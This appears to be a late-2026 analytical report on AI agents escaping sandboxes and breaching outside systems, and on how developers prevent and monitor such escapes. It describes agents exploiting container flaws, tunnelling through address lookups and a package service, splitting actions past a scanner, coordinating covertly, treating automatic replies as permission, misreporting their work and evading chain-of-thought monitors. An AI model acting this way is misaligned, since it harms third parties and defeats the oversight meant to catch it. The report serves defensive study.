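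| May–June | OpenAI | Web research | Turned reading into writing | OpenAI staff, by the researchers' best guess | Public by September | Wiki filled with posts |
| 28 May, 9 June | Unconfirmed | — | — | Transluce | Up to four months | No sign of compromise in Canada |
| 18 June | OpenAI | — | — | — | Public after 14 weeks | Medicare portal entered, no personal data |
| 18 July | Anthropic | Tasks on random web pages | Allowed | Anthropic | Public after 12 weeks | False tip to police |
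| 25–28 July | Anthropic, OpenAI | AISI's cyber test | Allowed | AISI | About three days | None found |
| By 5 August | Meta | Irregular's cyber test | Misconfiguration | — | — | One company hacked |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training run | Got past an address filter | OpenAI | Five days at most | None known |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | — | — | OpenAI | — | No compromise found at the SEC or Census Bureau |
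| By 25 September | Unconfirmed | — | — | Transluce | — | Failed attempt on the Education Department |
| 20 October | Google, according to Trajectory Labs | Impossible task | Allowed, later restricted | Epoch AI | While it was going on | Probing of a live site |

RubyGems and Epoch AI noticed the agents because their activity was conspicuous. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the breached organisations, and neither had detected anything.

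AISI was the quickest of the testers, but even it relied on a general security alert about unusual traffic leaving its systems. Its staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### What the counts cannot show

Anthropic's first search is one of the few that report how many runs were checked. It found six out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That total includes every run in which Claude could have got online. A rate based only on runs with a connection that was actually open would be more useful, but Anthropic hasn't published the number of those runs. If there were only a few hundred, six would be a high proportion.

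According to AISI's figures, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs and none of the 44 runs with other models. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents picked up what earlier ones had left, so the runs were not independent. All of them also involved the same kind of difficult task. The difference between the models is probably real, but the 21% rate can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

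METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, whether or not it touched anyone else's system. METR began the list for a report on February and March 2026, before that summer's disclosures. It took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of over 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Companies supplied two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. A developer that published nothing would therefore hardly appear in the list, however its agents behaved.

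Incomplete disclosure also makes it hard to compare companies. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of the cases public, Infobae reports. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also gives the figure of 80. According to Inc. Russia, the complaint adds that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and a loss of control does not necessarily harm an outsider. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says that all the large developers face such risks. If the figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of its cases, and nobody has a similar count for other companies.

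Most of the cases surfaced between July and October because that was when people were looking, so the dates don't show that agents are getting worse. OpenAI disclosed six incidents on 16 September alone (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but that isn't conclusive, since Anthropic's initial scan had missed a case.

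Some of the cases may also overlap. Anthropic, Meta and Google together reported up to eight breached organisations in Irregular's tests, and at least some of those breaches came from the same fault. If different developers' agents ran the same exercise, they could have breached the same company. In October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that agents under test had broken into Indian organisations and read business records. The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents accessed confidential Indian business records, CERT-In says* reports that none of the organisations had noticed and that the agency learned of the break-ins from the developers. CERT-In named neither the developers nor the victims, so these may be new cases or ones the developers had already disclosed without naming the victims.

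## The view that escapes should be prevented

The case for prevention is that an alert protects an outsider only if somebody reads it, understands it and stops the agent before it does damage. After a late alert, a victim can still replace stolen passwords but can't undo the theft of files. In 2026 the damage often happened before anyone stopped the agent. At Hugging Face, agents went from their first command to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, and OpenAI needed about nine days to connect the breach with its own test. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour and still ran on 15 real systems.

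An escaped agent can do harm before anyone stops it, even if the escape is noticed quickly. In the escape of 20 September, an OpenAI agent had to name the author of a blog post from a few clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it looked for another way out and ended up putting questions to a public chatbot. A monitor noticed within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), and a person began reviewing the case soon afterwards. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. An agent looking for passwords instead of an author's name would have had the same amount of time.

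OpenAI now wants a boundary that holds "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to its October announcement, quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). In practice, this means planning for every agent, including those doing office work, as if it were an intruder.

### The layers in OpenAI's plan

On 9 July an agent in the ExploitGym evaluation took full control of the machine running its sandbox, then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent got out through the Artifactory package service. OpenAI's technical report describes this sequence and the layers of protection the company is adding so that one failure no longer leads to the next.

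The innermost layer is the sandbox. Until July, OpenAI ran much of its research work in containers, which keep programs apart but share the core of one operating system. A flaw in that core can let a program out. On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw of this kind to leave the container that held Artifactory and take over the machine underneath. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines, each with its own operating system. An agent that takes over that operating system is still inside the virtual machine and needs another flaw to get out.

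Two separate sets of network controls surround the virtual machine, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. If an agent gets past the first, the second should still block its traffic, provided the agent can't rewrite the rules. Agents came close to rewriting them on 19 July. After gaining control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems, they created new public entry points that may have exposed some internal machines to the internet. The plan therefore includes controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

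The network controls allow traffic only to approved destinations. A list of forbidden destinations would be weaker, because someone would have to anticipate every bad route. High-risk work can't have internet access, even indirectly, and uses stored copies of any web pages it needs. The September agent got past these controls because the service that looks up internet addresses was passing queries to the outside, and the agent put its questions into those queries. OpenAI has since limited the lookups to approved names and added blocks at two independent points.

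None of this helps if agents can get around it more easily through a supporting service, as they could through Artifactory. OpenAI has removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can still reach.

Credentials are part of the same problem. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, it withdrew the shared login from new workloads. Giving each run its own credentials would go further. A stolen login would then give access only to what that run could reach, it could expire when the run ended, and staff could trace it to a particular agent. But the service also has to reject callers with no credentials. The agents' second message board appeared two days after the rebuild, and a day later agents got the new service to issue anonymous access tokens valid for a year.

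The last part of the plan is regular automated testing. Secure settings don't stay secure, because people make mistakes and several harmless changes, made weeks apart, can together create a vulnerability. OpenAI has teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gives them the code and configuration and sets goals such as reaching an outside server.

### What Anthropic changed

No agent had to escape in Anthropic's July incidents, because someone had left the internet connection open. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else kept the agent off the internet.

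Anthropic's changes therefore focus more on checking containment. It has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run the tests offline by default, connected only to the model, and to verify the setup before each one. Testers should also first tell the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic follows the same rules internally. It has also moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation, and its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default, as OpenAI's now do.

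Another change is a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment. It blocks the action before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. This monitoring works before the action, so it avoids the delay that weakens an ordinary alert. Anthropic later tested its blocking tools against further reported incidents, and they stopped every one, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That is encouraging, though the company already knew what those cases looked like.

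Those incidents came from ordinary web tasks as well as security tests. In one, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script and used the flaw to run commands on the university's server. On 9 October Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.

### What a second layer is worth

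The following numbers are invented. A developer launches 20,000 runs, 5% of the agents try to leave the sandbox, and 0.1% of those attempts succeed. That makes 1,000 attempts and one expected escape. If the developer adds a second, independent layer that fails 1% of the time, the expected number of escapes falls to 0.01, or one for every hundred batches of 20,000 runs.

The multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail for unrelated reasons. Otherwise, the calculation must use how often the second layer fails when the first already has. Suppose both layers trust the same package service, and half of the agents that beat the first layer do so by taking over that service, which gets them past the second layer too. The expected number of escapes is then about 0.5, fifty times the figure the multiplication gives.

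Layers protect even less when agents share discoveries. Suppose the layers really are independent and the agents make their attempts one after another, but any agent that gets past the first layer posts its method for the rest. After the first layer fails once, every later agent starts at the second layer, with its own 1% chance of getting through.

| Invented case (1,000 attempts) | Chance of at least one escape |
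|---|---|
| One layer | 63% |
| Two independent layers, agents working alone | 1% |
| Two layers, half of the first-layer breaches through a service both trust | 40% |
| Two independent layers, agents sharing what they find | 59% |

OpenAI had both problems in July, because Artifactory was the shared service and also carried the message board. Agents can even share unintentionally. The agents that regained control of Artifactory on 19 July used key material that earlier agents had left behind.

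Containing agents requires keeping them apart from one another as well as off the internet, and keeping them apart may be harder. OpenAI's test agents found that they could signal to each other by changing data in a processor's short-term memory and timing how long it took to load, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's monitoring now also checks for models that try to collaborate.

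### Fewer attempts

A developer can also reduce the share of agents that try to leave, which is 5% in the invented example. Much of the trouble in July came from the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, which were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. If attempts to leave in the example followed the same pattern, dropping the unsolved tasks would cut the number of attempts from 1,000 to about 70.

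But some of those tasks may be solvable, and very hard tasks are the ones that show how far a new model has advanced. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, which a designer can do by solving it. This check would have caught some of the faults in 2026, such as targets that were offline. It doesn't help when a tool breaks halfway through a run, and in September a poor search tool was enough to cause problems. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work on a task, and it had given some of them far more reasoning than its public products allow.

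Training can raise the attempt rate as well. OpenAI had rewarded agents that got their results by probing the systems around them, and the probing became more common. That is a correlation within one training run. Anthropic tested the cause more directly by training a model of the same class as its Opus models on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked the developer's systems and those of third parties. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models went as far. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can produce this behaviour, but not how much of the behaviour in July it explains, because another AI model simulated every tool response and training on 80 faulty environments in a row is unusual.

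Training environments are also hard to keep free of faults. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating. It repaired the flagged environments before using them again, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use.

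The easiest way to reduce attempts may be to give agents the instructions and harness that customers' versions have. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that this can reduce attacks on infrastructure a hundredfold. In the invented example, a drop that size would leave ten attempts and 0.01 expected escapes, as good a result as the second layer gives. But OpenAI attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, and its use of "can" suggests that the figure is the best result rather than the average. It is also unclear whether the drop would hold when agents interact with each other. OpenAI counts messages from peers among the causes of the July attack, and an agent that keeps to its limits when alone may not do so after reading that all the others have gone ahead.

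A security exercise that AISI gave GPT-6 Astra before its release provides further reason for doubt. The internet was simulated, and the model's cyber classifiers were off. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. Astra completed one on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still sometimes carried out a complete attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

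Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The result might have been different if the reply had been a plain no.

OpenAI maintains that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This and AISI's finding could both be true, because OpenAI refers to a whole suite of tests, whereas AISI drew on past incidents to look for one kind of failure. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled model, though AISI found that it also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often. AISI adds that the models may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. For a developer designing a sandbox, though, a model that rarely misbehaves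 but succeeds more often when it does is no easier to contain.

### Unknown flaws, wrong settings and cost

A layer of containment fails when an agent finds a flaw nobody knew about, and the newest models are good at finding such flaws. OpenAI's test agents found new flaws in open-source software and ways out of virtual machines. After July the company closed most of the connections between its research systems and the outside, but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these remaining connections and gained limited internet access through them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. That claim doesn't rule out escape, and it depends on the monitors working.

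One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its maintainers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So a developer can install every released update and still have a flaw that the software's maintainers have already fixed.

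On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened without planting a route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

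The network had no human or AI defenders, and some of the usual Windows protections were off. The models never had internet access, so they didn't show that they could escape a well-built sandbox. But a sandbox is also a hardened network, and the success rate rose from zero to 100% in one generation of models. The 0.1% in the invented example therefore can't be a fixed property of the sandbox, and a developer would have to measure it again for each new model.

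Zero Energy was also set up wrongly, with a router fault that let the models reach protected internal systems directly, although AISI had meant them to break into the network's external machines first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models started further inside than it had intended. Specialists built this network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. If they can miss such a fault, developers will too, which is a good argument for Anthropic's rule of checking before every run.

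Isolating AI systems would also make research harder. Steven Adler, a former researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever else they are. He doubted the gain would be worth it for a company acting alone. One of OpenAI's security engineers wrote anonymously on X in September that "just unplug it" isn't a simple request, because thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which depend on many different tools and resources.

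OpenAI has since done a version of what Adler thought too burdensome. It trains its most advanced models in what it calls an offline world, made of stored web pages that agents can search and browse for practice. The tighter rules of August had already caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But the researchers didn't have to move to Iowa, because OpenAI kept some outside connections that it needs to run and monitor its experiments. Adler's objection therefore applies to complete disconnection. It still has some force, because OpenAI's test agents found a way through the connections that remained.

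Prevention by isolation also ends when a model goes on sale, because customers buy agents to use the live web. An agent can't book a flight on a stored copy. Some testers also want real internet access, as AISI did in July. Willison found it unsurprising that agents tested with that access and with their classifiers off attacked real targets. OpenAI accepts the general point in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it plans to rely mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own conduct and on product controls once people are using it. The company adds that the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough.

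### Not running the model

A model can't escape while it isn't running, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both at times resorted to pausing work. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

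OpenAI paused training again after the September escape and resumed on 1 October. It counts the pause as 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The California lawsuit's figure is five days, possibly because OpenAI didn't announce the pause until 25 September. On either count, the pause was long enough to find and patch particular holes, but it can't have changed much about what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI has said that it won't resume training the model that escaped.

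A developer can also hold back a model, as OpenAI did in late September when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, went ahead without asking the user, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

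Over the seven weeks in between, the models' behavior seems to have returned to the earlier standard but not improved on it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but it is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, is better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. Zvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that unchanged scores mean alignment is falling behind, because the models are becoming more capable, and the results from Zero Energy support him.

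Withholding a release also doesn't prevent harm from runs inside the company. The model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release. To prevent that attack by not running the model, OpenAI would have had to decide against the evaluation. In September, it proposed a procedure that would force such a decision earlier, by requiring the developer to write a safety case before a large training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI's proposal extends their use from deploying a system to training one.

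For a sandbox, the argument would have to cover the same points as the invented example: how many agents will try to leave, how often each layer fails, and why the layers won't fail together. The third point would have been hard to defend on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations. Responders had just found that agents had taken over the service the boundary depended on, and some responders also knew that the agents were talking to each other. A requirement to write the argument down might have led someone to consider those two facts together, or it might have produced a document saying that the known flaw had a patch.

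By December the proposal was partly in force. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that it uses safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead, and that the evidence includes large-scale attacks by its own agents. A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. Frontier training continues without live internet access, and OpenAI hasn't specified which improvements would lead it to restore access. The company still judges its own safety cases, though an internal advisory group may review its decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the four outside assessors OpenAI engaged in November complement the safety cases. The arrangement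 gives them no power to stop a run.

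## The view that agents should be watched

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the July break-in, thinks that developers who concentrate only on securing their test environments are fighting a "losing battle". She argues in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that agents will be much more capable in six months, and that if they have the same motives they will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. She wants developers to build models that aren't motivated to cheat, with minimum standards for every developer. The science for building such models doesn't exist yet, so for now her argument also supports watching the agents, because someone has to notice in time if a boundary fails.

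Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt package service at 00:06 on 8 July and ran their first command on a Hugging Face server 88 hours later. An alert early in those 88 hours could have stopped the attack before it started, if OpenAI had acted on it. There won't always be that much time to respond, since Mythos 5's malicious package did its damage within about an hour.

Monitoring also helps where an agent can reach other people's systems without escaping from anything, as in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, AISI's cyber ranges and ordinary customer use. Whoever runs the agent then has to look at what it does on those systems.

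### Records from networks, logins and machines

A network monitor records which machines connect to which, when, and how much data they exchange. It is good at detecting large-scale activity, such as the port sweep that set off the 27 June alert. OpenAI is adding detectors for intrusions, unusual traffic volumes and data leaving its systems.

But a breach of someone else's system can look ordinary from the developer's end. Many legitimate programs download files from Hugging Face. In July the agents' requests also left through Artifactory, where outgoing traffic was normal, and the agents passed instructions to the Hugging Face machines they controlled through a public dataset on the site. A network monitor at OpenAI would have recorded little more than requests to well-known services, since encryption usually hides what a visitor does there.

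Records of identity and credential use show which account did what, and when an account gained new powers. The 19 July alert that led OpenAI to discover the whole affair was of this kind, and concerned unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. A similar signal was available three weeks earlier, on 26 June, when agents created two administrator accounts on Artifactory within nine minutes of each other. Responders didn't find the administrator-level compromise until 5 July. People create such accounts rarely enough that a developer could handle an alert for every one.

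A login to an outside service appears in that service's records, not the developer's. When an agent uses a customer's exposed token, Hugging Face sees what looks like the customer, and OpenAI may see nothing. But a developer can still search for the stolen credential in the files and messages that its agents save. OpenAI's responders made the connection this way on 20 July, and software could run the same search continuously.

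OpenAI also plans to use tripwires based on deception. A common one is a fake password left where only an intruder would look. Nobody has an honest reason to use it, so nearly every alert it triggers is real. But an agent that goes straight for an outsider's password won't trigger the tripwire.

Sensors on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox, record which programs start and whether any gain control they shouldn't have. These sensors offer the best chance of catching an agent as it breaks out. On 9 July, two days before the break-in, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI is now installing more sensors to detect such events.

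An agent can reach the internet without taking over the host if the connection is already open or if a service it is allowed to use will forward its requests. So host sensors would probably have shown nothing unusual in most of Anthropic's cases. An agent that controls the host may be able to interfere with the sensors. The passwords that agents read on 19 July included some for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

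### The agent's reasoning and the order of its actions

In the invented example of Tern Weather, an agent forecasting ice-cream sales used someone else's login. Dunmore, which ran the agent, would have found very little in the three kinds of record above. The network log would show a visit to a weather site, as the task required. Tern would hold the record of the login, and the host would look normal. But the agent might well have written in its reasoning that the login was not its own.

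This is the main reason to read an agent's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. The July agents often acknowledged in their chains of thought that Hugging Face was outside their task, so a reviewer reading them would not have had to infer it.

The sequence of an agent's actions matters too, because each step can look acceptable when the result is not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained to work for very long periods. In one, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the test it was working on came with instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox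 and then posted the results on GitHub. In the other, a scanner blocked something the model was trying to do, so it did it in pieces that the scanner let through. The model said, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was getting round the scanner.

OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can pause a session while the user reviews it. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it discovered that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had been using a monitor suited to this kind of behaviour for several weeks, but it hadn't applied such monitoring to every run in which models used tools.

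Monitoring an agent's reasoning is less useful when the agent is mistaken. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently believed that the real company it broke into was part of the exercise, so a monitor checking its reasoning for signs of intentional wrongdoing would have found none. To catch this kind of mistake, a reviewer has to know which systems are in scope and compare them with the ones the agent is accessing.

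Having a large model read everything would be expensive, so OpenAI's monitors work in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Anything suspicious goes to a reviewer model, which examines the reasoning and tool calls, and then to an investigative agent that can read the full transcript. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists one more automated investigation before a person is involved.

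Even when done in stages, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, the requirement has also covered every other use of Astra with tools.

### Comparing many runs

A reviewer can understand some of what happened in July only by comparing several transcripts. On 9 July one agent urged another to try something that might permanently crash its run. The second agent agreed, announced the experiment and never reported back. Its transcript ends soon afterwards. A reviewer who read only that transcript would see a strange message and a crash, and crashes are common. Other agents treated the silence as the result of the experiment and warned each other not to repeat it.

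METR reconstructed the collaboration by matching messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from one coordinator, sometimes through other agents. A reviewer looking at only one of the nine would have seen an agent following an instruction, without knowing that the same coordinator was directing many others.

Software can do some of this matching without understanding the messages, by looking for things that isolated runs shouldn't have in common, such as an odd phrase, an unfamiliar outside address, or a file that one agent saved and another opened. The researchers who traced the RubyGems flood to OpenAI used much the same method from outside. Many matches will be innocent, because thousands of agents download the same packages. And if agents share a login, as they did with Artifactory until July, many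 agents look like one in the service's records.

Large groups should in one respect be easier to catch, because each additional member gives the monitor another chance to flag someone. Suppose 700 agents join an attack and the monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each of them. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one alert is 99.9%. But if the monitor misses them all for the same reason, such as a shorthand it can't read, monitoring 700 agents is no better than monitoring one. The agents in July wrote to each other in a dense shorthand that METR found difficult to interpret without a lot of context.

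### From an alert to a pause

This invented case follows the procedure OpenAI adopted after July. At 02:00, an agent in an evaluation logs in to an outside company's server with a password it found online. The classifiers flag the login, the later stages read the transcript, and at 02:10 the system reports that the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary.

OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of that point, so the message should arrive by 02:40. An alert this severe pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Responders may end the experiment at once. If they can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes, by 03:10, that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

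The agent could therefore spend 70 minutes on the company's server without anyone breaking the rules. In practice, staff may be much faster. In the escape of 20 September, a person started reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run still continued for over two hours because the automatic stop failed.

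Monitoring can still fail if staff receive a correct alert and misjudge it, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI's answer is that staff who are unsure now need a reason to let the evaluation continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. This is an improvement, but it might not have helped in June, because the staff weren't unsure. They apparently took the port sweep for part of the hacking test. For the rule to work, staff must treat an alert as a false alarm only if the agent stayed within its scope, not merely because they can explain why it was scanning the network.

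Responders also need to be able to stop everything affected. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work using the model family behind the attack. On 29 July they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. OpenAI is developing tools to halt runs by type of agent or evaluation, and a way to end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, took this view further. The guidelines propose an alert that pages someone and automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

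### Review before the action

An agent can send a file in a second, faster than an alert can reach anyone. The alternative is to check the action before it happens, as the optional reviewer in Codex does for tool calls that need elevated permissions. It blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

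A training run or evaluation usually has no user to ask, so the reviewer must be able to refuse on its own. An automatic reply is a poor substitute for a user's answer, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated such a reply as approval in AISI's tests.

Reviewing actions before they run has two weaknesses. A reviewer that looks at one call at a time can miss a forbidden action that an agent has split into harmless-looking parts. It can also interrupt legitimate work by wrongly blocking calls. If it wrongly blocked 0.1% of calls and a typical run included 200 calls that needed review, about 18% of runs would have at least one wrongful block. Codex limits these interruptions by reviewing only calls that need elevated permissions, which leaves the other calls unreviewed.

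The two methods work best together because the reviewer can stop plainly dangerous calls while the slower monitor works out what the agent is trying to achieve.

### The replay of the July attack

OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have caught the July agents. In August it said the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later gave more precise figures from a replay of the recorded activity. According to Business Today, the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

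It isn't clear which escape this refers to. An alert half an hour after agents first got online on 8 July would have been far more than 30 hours early. The 30-hour figure fits better with the night of 9 July, when an agent got past the network controls. If that is the escape OpenAI means, the replay figures don't show whether the monitor would have noticed the earlier internet access or the start of the message board.

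Thirty hours would still have been enough time to stop the attack. But the replay can't show how well the monitor would handle a new kind of attack. OpenAI ran the test itself, on a case it knew in detail, with monitoring it had expanded because of that case. It acknowledges that hindsight helped its retrospective reviews recognise this kind of behaviour.

The replay also covers only the alert, not whether the people on call that night would have believed it. An early alert means little unless we know how many harmless runs the same settings would have flagged, because a monitor that flags everything will always flag a harmful run early.

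In an earlier replay, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved and let the model act again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But the model didn't necessarily repeat its original actions, so the replay wasn't an exact test of the original failures.

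OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks and audits its current traffic. The best evidence that the monitors work is probably the escape in September, which the monitor flagged while it was happening, even though nobody had prepared it for that case. But this is only one success, and a developer can't count the breaches its monitors miss until someone finds them another way.

### How many alerts staff can check

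These numbers are also invented. A developer launches 100,000 runs a day, and in 10 of them the agent breaks into someone else's system. The monitor detects 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs, so staff receive 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones each day. At 30 minutes each, checking them takes about 55 hours, a full day's work for seven people. Although the monitor wrongly flags so few harmless runs, only about one alert in twelve is real, because harmless runs far outnumber breaches.

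The developer could make the monitor more sensitive or add a second reviewer that checks each alert before a person sees it. In the last row of this table, the second reviewer forwards 95% of true alerts and 5% of false ones.

| Invented monitor | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 55 |
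| Detects 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 505 |
| The first monitor plus a second reviewer | 8.6 | 5 | 63% | 7 |

The second reviewer saves 48 hours of work a day and misses about one true alert every two days. Most developers would accept that, which helps explain why OpenAI's system has several stages. These figures depend on the second reviewer being good at telling apart the cases that confused the first. If it is a similar model with similar blind spots, it will save less time or miss more breaches.

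False alarms also make people less careful with true ones. Someone who has correctly dismissed eleven alerts is likely to rush the twelfth. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments in much the same way, even though they weren't being paged in the middle of the night.

An automatic pause makes this less dangerous. Freezing 100 harmless runs out of 100,000 disrupts little work, so the developer can pause each suspicious agent first and check afterwards. Stopping the whole training run or evaluation that the agent belongs to is more disruptive, and staff can consider that decision more carefully if the agent is already paused.

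### Less informative reasoning

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it.

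Part of the concern is how Astra works. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that some of its reasoning steps are not in natural language, so people can't read them directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, criticised The Information's initial report of this for causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique.

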